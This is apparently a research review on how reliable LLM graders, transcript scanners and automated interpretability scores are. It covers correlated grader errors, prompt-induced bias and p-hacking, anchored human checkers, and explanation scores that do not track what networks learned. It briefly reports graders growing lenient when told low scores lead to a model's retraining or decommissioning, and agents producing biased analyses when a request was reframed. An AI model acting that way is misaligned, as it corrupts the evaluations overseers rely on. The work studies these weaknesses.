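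Mixing strong and weak graders made a bigger difference. The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of graders from 1.9 to 3.8. But majority-vote accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%. A weak grader's errors differ from a strong grader's partly because it makes so many more of them. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate panel tested.

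Li and colleagues improved both accuracy and diversity with a more selective approach. They started with the most accurate graders, then replaced at most two redundant ones with models that were less accurate alone. This raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and finding the right replacements requires cases with known answers.

A panel can outperform its best member, as the one in *SynthAVE* did. But in Kohli's study, the best single grader was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the panel on one dataset, 2.5 points more accurate on another and about equally accurate on the third. A researcher without labelled cases would not know which grader is best, so a panel may still be the safer option.

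*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the most worrying result for anyone using a second grader as a check. It took 84 cases in which Jev Choice, a cheaper grading system, had been confident and wrong, and compared its answers with those of three language models. In each of three configurations, at least 242 of the language models' 252 verdicts gave the same wrong answer. Taking the middle of the three scores corrected at most two of the 84 errors. Confident errors are the ones a second grader most needs to catch, but the paper deliberately selected them, so this is not a typical error rate. Some of the human labels may also have been wrong.

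Current evaluations still examine a case more closely only when graders disagree. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 grade each case independently, and GPT-6 Astra decides the cases on which they disagree. If the first three make the same mistake, the case never reaches GPT-6 Astra. None of these studies measured error correlations on long agent transcripts, but four or more models shared some false alarms in computer-security logs, which suggests that the problem extends to logs. To measure how often a unanimous panel is wrong, researchers need people to label some of the unanimous cases.

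## Whether the analysis confirms what the analyst expects

A researcher who already suspects a model of misbehaving adds a source of error that, unlike graders' preferences for position, length or their own answers, depends on what the researcher expects to find. The suspicion can influence the question, the choice of results to keep, and the judgement of the person who checks them. The experiments on this used survey data, political texts and single answers rather than long agent transcripts, so they are better evidence of how these errors arise than of how often they occur in transcript analysis.

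### Leading questions

The wording of even a plain yes-or-no question can push a grader towards an answer. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 graders each question in two opposite forms, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A consistent grader would answer yes to one and no to the other. GPT-5-mini contradicted itself least often, in 5.7% of cases on average across four tasks, and Llama 3.2 1B most often, in 66%.

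In one example, a grader read a reply to a request for a phishing email. The grader answered yes when asked whether the reply gave usable guidance for the attack, and yes when asked whether the reply avoided giving such guidance. It gave a reason each time, so a researcher who had asked only one of the questions would not have noticed a problem. Even GPT-5 contradicted itself 11% of the time on questions of this type. Some of the contradictions may reflect trouble with negation rather than a tendency to agree with whatever the question suggests.

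Background information can also influence a verdict. In *Context Over Content*, three graders judged the same 1,520 responses under different system prompts. They were more lenient when told that low scores would cause the model that wrote the responses to be retrained or decommissioned.

Instructions to argue one side have much larger effects. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) had a model write reports from summaries of four invented studies, varying only the instructions. Another model judged whether each report drew the wrong conclusion. The table gives the share judged to have done so, out of 30 reports per cell.

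| What the data showed | Neutral | "Completely honest" | Harshly critical | Seeking significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| An apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, ample data | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| No clear effect, too little data | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

The critical instruction led the model to dismiss a real effect as suspect. The 100% figure is more surprising, because most of those reports described a study too small to be conclusive as a clean null result, rather than claiming the positive result the prompt encouraged. One-sided instructions can therefore cause errors in a direction the researcher did not intend.

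The exact percentages are uncertain. The judging model labeled nearly all the critical reports on the real effect both factually wrong and different only in tone, although its instructions reserved the second label for reports with the right conclusion. All 30 reports in each cell also concerned the same summary, so the table covers only four cases. But Balani and Panda read the reports themselves and confirmed that the model's reasoning had led it to reject a real effect. A researcher who asks for every sign that an agent was deceptive should likewise expect a one-sided argument for deception rather than a judgment of whether the agent was deceptive.

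### A belief stated in the prompt

A researcher might mention a suspicion without asking for any particular result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether this is enough to bias an analysis. They gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. A short paragraph in the prompt gave each agent either a pro-immigration or an anti-immigration view, and all were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

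The pro-immigration agents tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, and the anti-immigration agents tended to report that it lowers support. The gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare. The two groups still reported different effects, with a gap 40% as large as on the real data.

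The two groups of agents had almost identical results after the first round, but diverged as they decided what to try next. In one comparison, two agents obtained nearly the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting it and added controls. Both responses are defensible, but only the agent that found the result unwelcome checked it further. The agents then widened the gap by choosing final results that fitted their assigned views.

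Across this and three similar questions, another model checked 160 analyses for major errors in method and passed 86% of them. People with advanced training in statistics reviewed 40 of the analyses, and a majority of reviewers passed 31. The reviewers often disagreed, so a pass is not strong evidence of quality. The gaps between the groups were calculated only from analyses that passed the model's check, so that check did not remove the bias.

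Newer models were less suggestible in a similar experiment. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on nearly the same question, with 20 runs per condition. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies left their average estimates almost unchanged. With that prompt, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in five runs instead of two, and Codex in four instead of three, but these differences could easily be chance.

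The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with none. Their agents also had ten rounds to diverge and had to pick a single result, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run. The newer models may also be better at ignoring a stated belief.

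Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code, one of the newer agents, then declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two. Codex did so in five, up from three. Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its conclusions. The share that were negative and statistically significant rose from 19% to 26%.

The prompt mainly changed how Claude Code got from its estimates to a conclusion. Under the neutral prompt, ten of its 20 conclusions quoted a rule from its original plan, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Only two did so when the prompt asked for supporting results. Twelve of the 20 plans written under that prompt had no rule for reaching a verdict, and at least ten of those twelve runs ended in support. Setting the rule before seeing the results would probably have prevented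 many of these conclusions.

A request for a biased analysis can also look innocent. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which coding agents refused to produce significant results on demand, which they called scientific misconduct, but searched for such results when the prompt presented the task as reporting uncertainty. One prompt in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) similarly describes the search for support as a "red-team stress test". A safety researcher could write a similar prompt in good faith, asking for the strongest case that a model is deceptive.

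### Trying prompts until one works

A researcher can also reach the expected answer with neutral prompts, by trying enough of them. Suppose a researcher suspects model A of more deception than model B, although the two deceive equally often. The first scanner prompt shows no difference, so the researcher decides that it was too strict and writes another. If each of ten prompts independently has a 5% chance of showing a false difference, the chance that at least one will is

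1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

An honest researcher can do this. A prompt that finds nothing seems to need fixing, so they revise it until it finds the difference they expected, then stop because it seems to work.

Any chance difference between the two samples would affect all ten prompts applied to the same transcripts, so their results would not be independent. If the prompts always gave the same result, the risk would stay at 5%. Otherwise, it depends on how closely the results are related. If the test statistics are normally distributed and only false differences in the direction the researcher suspects count, the risk is about 25% when each pair of prompts has a correlation of 0.5, and about 15% when the correlation is 0.8.

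When results from different prompts depend on each other, a false difference is less likely, but if one occurs, several prompts will probably show it. Their agreement then makes the evidence look stronger than it is, as it does with graders that share errors.

The 5% is also optimistic. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's labels lead to a wrong conclusion. It had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto was economically left-wing or right-wing, using five to seven prompts per task. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, and compared the results from each set of model labels with those from human labels.

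They counted a false difference when only the model's labels gave a statistically significant result, a missed difference when only the human labels did, and a reversal when both did but in opposite directions. The overall risk is half the sum of the three error rates, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels.

| Labels from | Overall risk | False difference | Missed difference | Reversal |
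|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Random labelling | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

Larger models missed and reversed fewer real differences, but they reported false ones about as often as the smallest. Across all 18 models, the rate of false differences was between 26% and 33%. Random labels produced far fewer false differences, which suggests that the models made systematically more mistakes on one group of texts than on the other. On one task, some labels led to the wrong conclusion half the time despite a high F1 score of 0.93.

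Some of these "false" differences may be real. When the result from the human labels fell just short of statistical significance, changing a few labels could make it significant, and the rate of false differences approached 70% in such cases. But the rate was also high when the human result was far from the threshold, and the overall risk changed little when Baumann and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

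These rates are for a single model and prompt. A researcher who could choose among all the combinations in the study could find a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. With only the seven best models to choose from, the figure was 70%. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination gave a significant result in the opposite direction.

All 18 models are now old, and current ones probably label more accurately. But false differences were no rarer with the larger models in the study, so a researcher can't assume that a better model has solved the problem.

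### Which corrections helped

Using fewer labels, all from people, protected best against false differences. Baumann and colleagues found a false-difference rate of about 10% with 100 randomly chosen human labels and no model labels. When they added model labels for the remaining texts without correction, the rate was 30% or more. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk fell to about 20%.

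They also tested two statistical corrections. In design-based supervised learning, people label a random sample, and the researcher uses the model's errors on that sample to adjust the result for the full dataset. Confidence-driven inference directs more of the human labelling to texts that the model is likely to get wrong, then adjusts for the uneven sampling. It reduced the rate of false differences to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections missed real differences more often than simply combining human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points.

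Other measures helped less. Choosing the model that did best on a human-labelled sample reduced the overall risk by about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. Giving the model examples or a more detailed prompt made little difference once accuracy was taken into account.

Relying only on human labels would often be impractical for rare behaviour in transcripts. If 1% of transcripts contain deception, a random sample of 100 will contain about one case, which is too few to compare two models. Researchers would need to label many more transcripts, or oversample the ones a scanner flags and correct for the oversampling.

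Baumann and colleagues also recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tried. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher can still try out a released model before registering the plan. It proposes committing to an analysis that will use the next model to be released.

If researchers keep the results of all their analyses, they can also calculate how unusual the reported one is. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value for this:

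m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at least as low, share with a result at least as high)

For example, if a researcher tries 100 reasonable prompts and reports the one with the largest difference between models A and B, m is 2 × 1/100, or 0.02. A low m suggests that the researcher may have picked an extreme result, but a high m does not show that the result is true, because all the prompts could share the same bias.

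### Checkers who see the model's answer first

Human labels are a good check only if people reach them independently. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested what happens when people see a model's suggestions before choosing labels. In a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, groups of five labelled excerpts from community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts about health and vaccination in New York, with 20 possible labels such as "not wanting to get the virus". An excerpt received a label if at least three of the five workers chose it.

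Workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions chose between 81% and 87% of those labels, depending on how the interface presented the suggestions. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. When the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance, all five workers agreed with 38% of them, compared with 8% without suggestions.

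The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions changed the findings too, raising the number of excerpts in which people seemed to base their decisions on data from 4 to 19. That motive went from the least common of three personal motives for vaccination to tied for second.

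Workers who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers but were no faster. They did about as well as the other workers on questions that checked whether they understood the task, so a routine attention check would not have exposed the problem.

The higher F1 score can't count as independent confirmation of the model's labels, because the model had influenced the people whose labels it was scored against. The experiment does not show that the suggestions made those people's labels worse, since the task was subjective, unaided workers often disagreed, and a suggestion might have reminded someone of a label they had overlooked. Experts might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers did.

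Schroeder and colleagues showed workers only labels, whereas many transcript tools also show the model's reasons. A reason could help the reader spot a bad label, or it could make the label more persuasive by shaping how they interpret the passage. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this risk by having the person who checked the model's labels use its reasons only to find the relevant text, then judge each label from the passage alone. They acknowledge that the model's interpretation may still have influenced the checker. Someone who opens a cited passage to verify an analyst model's claim may be influenced in the same way, which weakens the argument that citations let people catch most errors.

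### When refining a rubric is legitimate

Researchers often have good reasons to change a prompt after seeing its results. Dubois and colleagues treat refining the question after exploring the logs as a normal step, since a researcher may not know at first what a behaviour looks like. Dunivin and colleagues show how prompts can fail without further refinement. Their prompts for labelling emails about software projects had F1 scores of 0.74 to 1.00 in testing. When the researchers audited positive labels from the full dataset, 8% to 54% were wrong, depending on the category.

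One recurring mistake was to treat a writer who was debating a criterion as if they were applying it. Dunivin and colleagues wrote instructions for a second model call to catch such errors, which raised F1 by 0.04 to 0.25. They tested the finished process on 150 new passages drawn at random. For rare categories, they also used cases from the audit that had shaped the instructions, so the test was not entirely independent of those instructions.

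In the deception example, the researcher could try ten prompts on one set of transcripts, choose one, and run it once on a separate set. That final test would have a 5% chance of showing a false difference, however many prompts the researcher had tried before it. The 5% figure no longer holds if the researcher is disappointed by the result, revises the prompt, and tests it on the second set again.

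Checking a pattern on new transcripts protects against chance results but not against a consistent bias in the scanner. If the scanner's prompt leads it to label model A's chatty style as deception, it will make the same error on the new transcripts.

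## Whether a high explanation score shows that an explanation is true

An explanation score measures how well a model can predict where a neuron or feature is active from a description of it. A false description can score well if the test texts don't include cases where it is wrong. Even if the description is true, it may not explain anything about what the network has learned or what the feature does.

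### From active texts to a score

OpenAI had GPT-4 describe each neuron in GPT-2 from the excerpts that activated the neuron most. GPT-4 then used only that description to guess the neuron's activation on every token of some test excerpts. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the true activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Researchers call this method simulation scoring.

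Simulation is expensive because the model must predict a value for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed cheaper tests for the features of sparse autoencoders. In detection, the scoring model reads whole passages and predicts which of them activate the feature. In fuzzing, the researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The researchers estimated that, with a Llama model as the scorer, detection would cost about $590 per 100,000 features and fuzzing about $680, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

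These scores are still informative. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. But people who judge a description by a handful of passages can miss the same errors as the scoring model.

Suppose, for example, that a feature is active on the name of a month only when it gives a deadline, as in "The report is due in March". The explainer reads several such texts and explains the feature as "names of months". This explanation is too broad, because the feature is inactive on "March" in "She was born in early March".

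The table shows how the description would score on two sets of ten six-word texts. It assumes that the scoring model follows the description exactly and that the feature is equally active in every deadline text. For fuzzing, each text has one marked word, which is the month if the text contains one.

| Test texts | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 deadlines, 5 texts with no month | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
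| 5 deadlines, 5 other texts that name a month | 0.67 | 50% | 50% |

Only the inactive texts differ between the two rows. In the second row, detection and fuzzing do no better than guessing.

Researchers usually pick the inactive texts at random, which makes the test more like the first row. If 2% of random texts name a month without giving a deadline, there is a 90% chance that five random texts will include none of these, and the false description will get a perfect score. A larger sample hardly helps, because in a detection test with 50 active and 50 random texts, the random texts would include one such text on average, and the description would still score about 99%.

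### What the most active texts leave out

The texts the explainer reads can also mislead it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, where people rather than a model looked for the patterns. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model. For a given neuron, they examined the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most.

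For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date. In the top sentences from novels, characters took things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Each group of sentences suggests a clear description of the neuron, but none of these descriptions fits the other two groups.

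Neuron 221 was not unusual, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples and 14% of the random sets.

However, both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. A clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent the concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues think the patterns appear partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also covers only a narrow part of the language. The annotators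 examined just 87 sets, but the gap between 14% and 80% is too large to be due to chance.

Explanations of autoencoder features have a milder version of the same problem. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written only from the texts that activated a feature most strongly were concise and specific but less accurate on texts that activated it weakly. Descriptions written from a wider range of examples covered more of the feature's activity, though some were too vague to be useful. A test that used only the most strongly activating texts would have missed the difference.

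### Testing the best-scoring explanations

OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of its explanations for 307,200 neurons scored poorly. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that each explanation accounted for most of its neuron's strongest activity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these high-scoring explanations.

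They first treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the explanation covers and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation, and the researchers put each into a sentence. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and left out the rest. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the explanation.

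The neurons were active on 64% of the examples that matched their descriptions (precision), and 50% of the examples on which the neurons were active matched the descriptions (recall). One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The descriptions had an average F1 score of 0.56, much better than the zero that Huang and colleagues got by pairing descriptions with neurons at random. The test is also stricter than OpenAI's claim, because it counts any activation above zero. Weak activity on unrelated words could explain much of the low recall, but not the low precision, because the neurons had no positive activation on 36% of the examples that should have activated them.

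Within this group, explanations with higher scores from OpenAI did no better on the stricter test (correlation −0.1). All the scores were between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that would weaken any correlation, but a researcher still could not have used the scores to pick the best of these explanations.

The second test examined whether the network uses the information that a neuron seems to represent. Suppose a neuron represents years. The researchers give the network the text "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. They then give it "The year after 2023 is" but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the network relies on this neuron for the year, it should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

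Huang and colleagues ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, times and places, concepts that cover 27% of OpenAI's explanations. They replaced the activations of groups of neurons, starting with those that had the highest explanation scores for the concept. In most tasks, this changed the answers about as often as replacing the same number of random neurons. The high-scoring neurons for numbers did better than random ones, but much worse than neurons chosen directly for being active on the relevant words.

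The researchers found no single neuron whose replacement changed the network's behaviour in the expected way. If a network spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons, even a perfect description of one of them will fail this test. But the neurons chosen directly had larger effects, so part of the problem was that the researchers had chosen the wrong neurons by using explanation scores.

These results concern GPT-2 XL and explanations written by the 2023 version of GPT-4. Researchers have since largely moved from neurons to autoencoder features, which Paulo and colleagues found get significantly higher explanation scores than neurons.

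### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A comparison of trained and random networks by Heap and colleagues suggests that even high scores for features may not reflect anything the network has learned. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on layers throughout each model, then did the same for three random versions of it and a control that received noise as input.

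| Version | What is random | Explanation scores | Variety of tokens that activate a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | High | Rises in later layers |
| Fully randomised | All parameters, with the same averages and spread as in the trained model | Often close to trained | Usually low |
| Randomised except embeddings | All parameters except those that convert tokens to and from numbers | Often close to trained | Usually low |
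| Untrained | The model's own starting parameters | Often close to trained | Usually low |
| Noise control | The numbers that represent each token, drawn afresh every time it occurs | Near chance | High in all layers |

The researchers took 100 features from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them and score the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing. The reported score is the probability that the scoring model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance. The scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, but the randomised versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest model. Detection gave similar results, as did some repeats that trained the autoencoders on ten times as much text.

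The noise control helps explain why random networks score so well. In a random network, the word "March" enters as the same list of numbers each time, and the random layers transform that list in much the same way. An autoencoder can then find a feature for "March", and an explainer can describe it correctly. In the noise control, "March" enters as different numbers each time, so there is little for an explainer to describe. Researchers can therefore use the scores to distinguish consistent features from noise, but not to distinguish concepts the network has learned from words in its input.

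Heap and colleagues could separate trained from random networks by measuring how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. Their measure is entropy. If p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on a given token in its top examples, then

entropy = −(sum over all tokens of p × log₂ p)

A feature that is active only on "March" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features. In random networks, features were typically active on one or a few tokens and did not become more complex in later layers.

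High entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract, because entropy was also high in the noise control. A feature that also has a high explanation score is harder to dismiss as noise or as a response to a single word. It could still be active on a varied but trivial set of tokens, such as words that begin with a capital letter.

Heap and colleagues found that the features of trained networks were more complex and abstract than those of random ones, and they do not claim that trained networks have learned no concepts. They also discuss an earlier experiment in which explanation scores did separate a trained network from a random one. Both networks had only one layer, which fits the larger gap that Heap and colleagues found in small models. In another experiment, researchers applied autoencoders to models trained on chess games and found much more meaningful structure in trained networks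 than in random ones. They suggest that text is different because many meaningful concepts in text are rare words, which an autoencoder can pick out even after random layers have transformed them. A useful chess concept, such as a fork, need not be rare. A score that separates trained from random networks in one setting therefore may not do so in another.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested whether scores depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead used trained networks and tested whether scores depend on what the autoencoder has learned. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the network's activations. The researchers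 set one of these parts to random values, limited or prevented its training, and trained the rest as usual.

GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each autoencoder, and a second copy used the descriptions to tell 50 active passages from 50 inactive ones for each feature. Average accuracy was 0.87 for an autoencoder with a partly random decoder and 0.90 for a fully trained one.

This decoder was only partly random, because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting points during training. The encoder could also learn freely. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder instead, random numbers largely determined which texts activated each feature, and only about 30% of the features in one design scored above 0.7. Scores therefore fell in the version that most directly randomised what the descriptions were about. The researchers are right that a score of 0.87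 can't prove that an autoencoder has learned good directions, but their results don't show that the scores generally fail to detect random features.

A separate test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Three of four common autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The test did not include written explanations, but it matters for them because even an accurate description of an autoencoder's feature can mislead if the network doesn't use that feature.

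### Whether the same feature scores well twice

The average score over many features can be stable even if individual scores are not. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored roughly 250 features from each of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means features keep their scores when the procedure changes, and a value near 0 means a feature's score under one version of the procedure barely predicts its score under another.

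| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random sample of active texts | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.35 and 0.16 |
| The explainer | 0.57 and 0.44 | 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.30 and 0.13 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 |

The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B. The scores of individual features on a new sample of texts from the same collection were almost unrelated to their earlier scores. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

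Low values could also mean that the features were about equally easy to describe, which would leave few lasting differences to measure. In either case, a researcher who publishes the ten best-scoring features from a single sample may mostly be picking features that scored well by chance.

Fuzzing scores changed a great deal when the description was merely reworded. Since Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, this noise might have hidden a real difference between trained and random networks. But it probably doesn't explain their main result, because random errors largely cancel out in an average over 100 features, detection gave similar results, and the noise control still scored far lower than the other versions.

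Autoencoder design explained little of the variation in scores for either model. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, it accounted for less than 7% of the variation, while the sample of texts accounted for 59%. Small differences between the published scores of two autoencoders may therefore come from how researchers measured the scores.

### Predicting activity and predicting effects

All three scoring methods test whether a description predicts when a feature is active, not what the feature does to the network's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help to count sentences, and the same description and score would fit both.

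Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that activity data generally can't determine the effect of changing a feature. In a simplified version of their argument, two networks each have activations along two directions, x and y. The first network outputs x and the second outputs x + 5y. If y is zero in every text a researcher has collected, the two networks give identical outputs on those texts, and any score calculated from these data is also identical. But setting y to 1 leaves the first network's output unchanged and adds 5 to the second's.

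A larger and more varied set of texts can reduce this problem because it is more likely to include cases where y is not zero. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, each group of comparable prompts in the test data had at most eleven members, so almost all of a typical change to a feature went beyond the observed data.

In one of their examples, a model completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Removing the feature that ranked first on activity data barely changed this, while removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. The researchers chose this example after the main analysis to illustrate the point, so it is not typical evidence.

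Their broader results are stronger. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, they removed single features and examined the cases where this changed the output. Predictions based on the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, got the direction of the effect right 91% to 97% of the time. Predictions based on the observed relationship between activity and output were right only 17% to 35% of the time. This is worse than a coin toss, probably in part because the second method used only the last token and predicted no change for features that were active only earlier. The experiment tested ways of choosing features, not describing them, but a description tested only on activity may likewise fail to capture how a feature affects the output.

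Researchers can also score a description of what a feature does. Paulo and colleagues increased a feature's activation while the model wrote text, then measured whether a scoring model assigned the description a higher probability after reading that text. One feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words related to reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple pattern. A researcher who looked only at its detection score of 0.6 might have dismissed it as meaningless.

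Features with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher effect scores, so the fuzzing score can't substitute for the effect score. This doesn't show that good descriptions of activity are bad descriptions of effects, because the fuzzing score was for a description of when the feature is active and the effect score was for a separate description of what it does. The effect scores also passed a null comparison, since they were clearly higher for a trained autoencoder than for a random one or for randomly assigned descriptions.

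*SAEExplainer* (2026) scores the same description in both ways. For activity, a model writes five texts that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and the description passes if the first group has the higher average activation. This test is lenient because "Names of months" would pass for the invented deadline feature if only one of the five texts mentioned a deadline and the neutral texts did not activate the feature. For effects, a judge must use the description to pick out the texts that the model wrote while the feature was amplified.

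Tests that measure the effects of changing features also need null comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether changing features could alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language. The autoencoder with the partly random decoder scored 0.73, and the fully trained one scored 0.72. An autoencoder with a fully random decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62. The procedure learns which of tens of thousands of features to change, so it may be able to find a combination that works even when the individual directions mean little.

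*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) sets different standards of evidence for the two kinds of claim. A description of activity should predict unseen examples, including inactive texts that closely resemble active ones, as the birthday texts resemble the deadline texts. A claim about a feature's role requires an intervention that produces the predicted effect, and even that supports only a claim about the intervention. A researcher who forces the reputation feature far above its normal level learns what the feature can make the model write, but not how much it contributes when the model writes about reputation without the intervention.

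## Whether explainers describe the model or repeat what they know

An explainer can produce a correct explanation while making little use of the evidence. It may have been trained on published research about the network, or it may correctly predict what such a network is likely to do. The same method may fail on a network that nobody has studied.

### An agent that already knew an answer

Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and had it explain the parts of six published circuits. A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out one task. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information from earlier words in a text to later ones. One well-known circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

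For each component, the agent studied the results so far, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose its next experiments. It could check which words a head attended to, convert internal states into likely next words, or replace a component's output with its output on a different sentence. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per analysis of a component. In a one-shot version, Claude received a fixed set of results and couldn't run more experiments, yet its explanations matched the published ones about as well as the agent's did.

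The extra experiments may have added little, or the test may have been too easy to show their value. GPT-5 judged each explanation by choosing the published description that fitted it best. Each circuit had only two to seven of these descriptions, so GPT-5 could match even a vague explanation to the right one.

Memory may also have helped both versions, since Claude could list specific heads in the Mary and John circuit, and their functions, without seeing any data. During the analysis, Claude had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms, so readers would have had little reason to suspect memorisation. For another circuit, which tracks the box each object is in, Claude did not say that it knew the published findings, but it guessed a similar algorithm. Researchers have explained only a small number of circuits, mostly for simple behaviours,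 which makes good guesses easier.

To test how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed shuffled results into the evidence for the Mary and John circuit:

mixed result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's accuracy fell substantially as α rose from 0 to 1, but only when α was above 0.7. If Claude were only reciting what it remembered, its accuracy should hardly have changed.

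Lower noise may have had only a small effect because Claude filled the gaps from memory, or because it could still see the real pattern. Suppose a result gives "Mary" a probability of 60%, and shuffling moves that 60% to a random word. At α = 0.7, "Mary" still has 18% and the random word has 42%. Across ten such results, the random words would have nothing in common, but a name from the sentence would come second each time.

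The fall at higher noise shows that Claude used the experiments, but not that it could have explained the circuit without having read about it, since a model may also abandon a remembered answer when the data contradict it.

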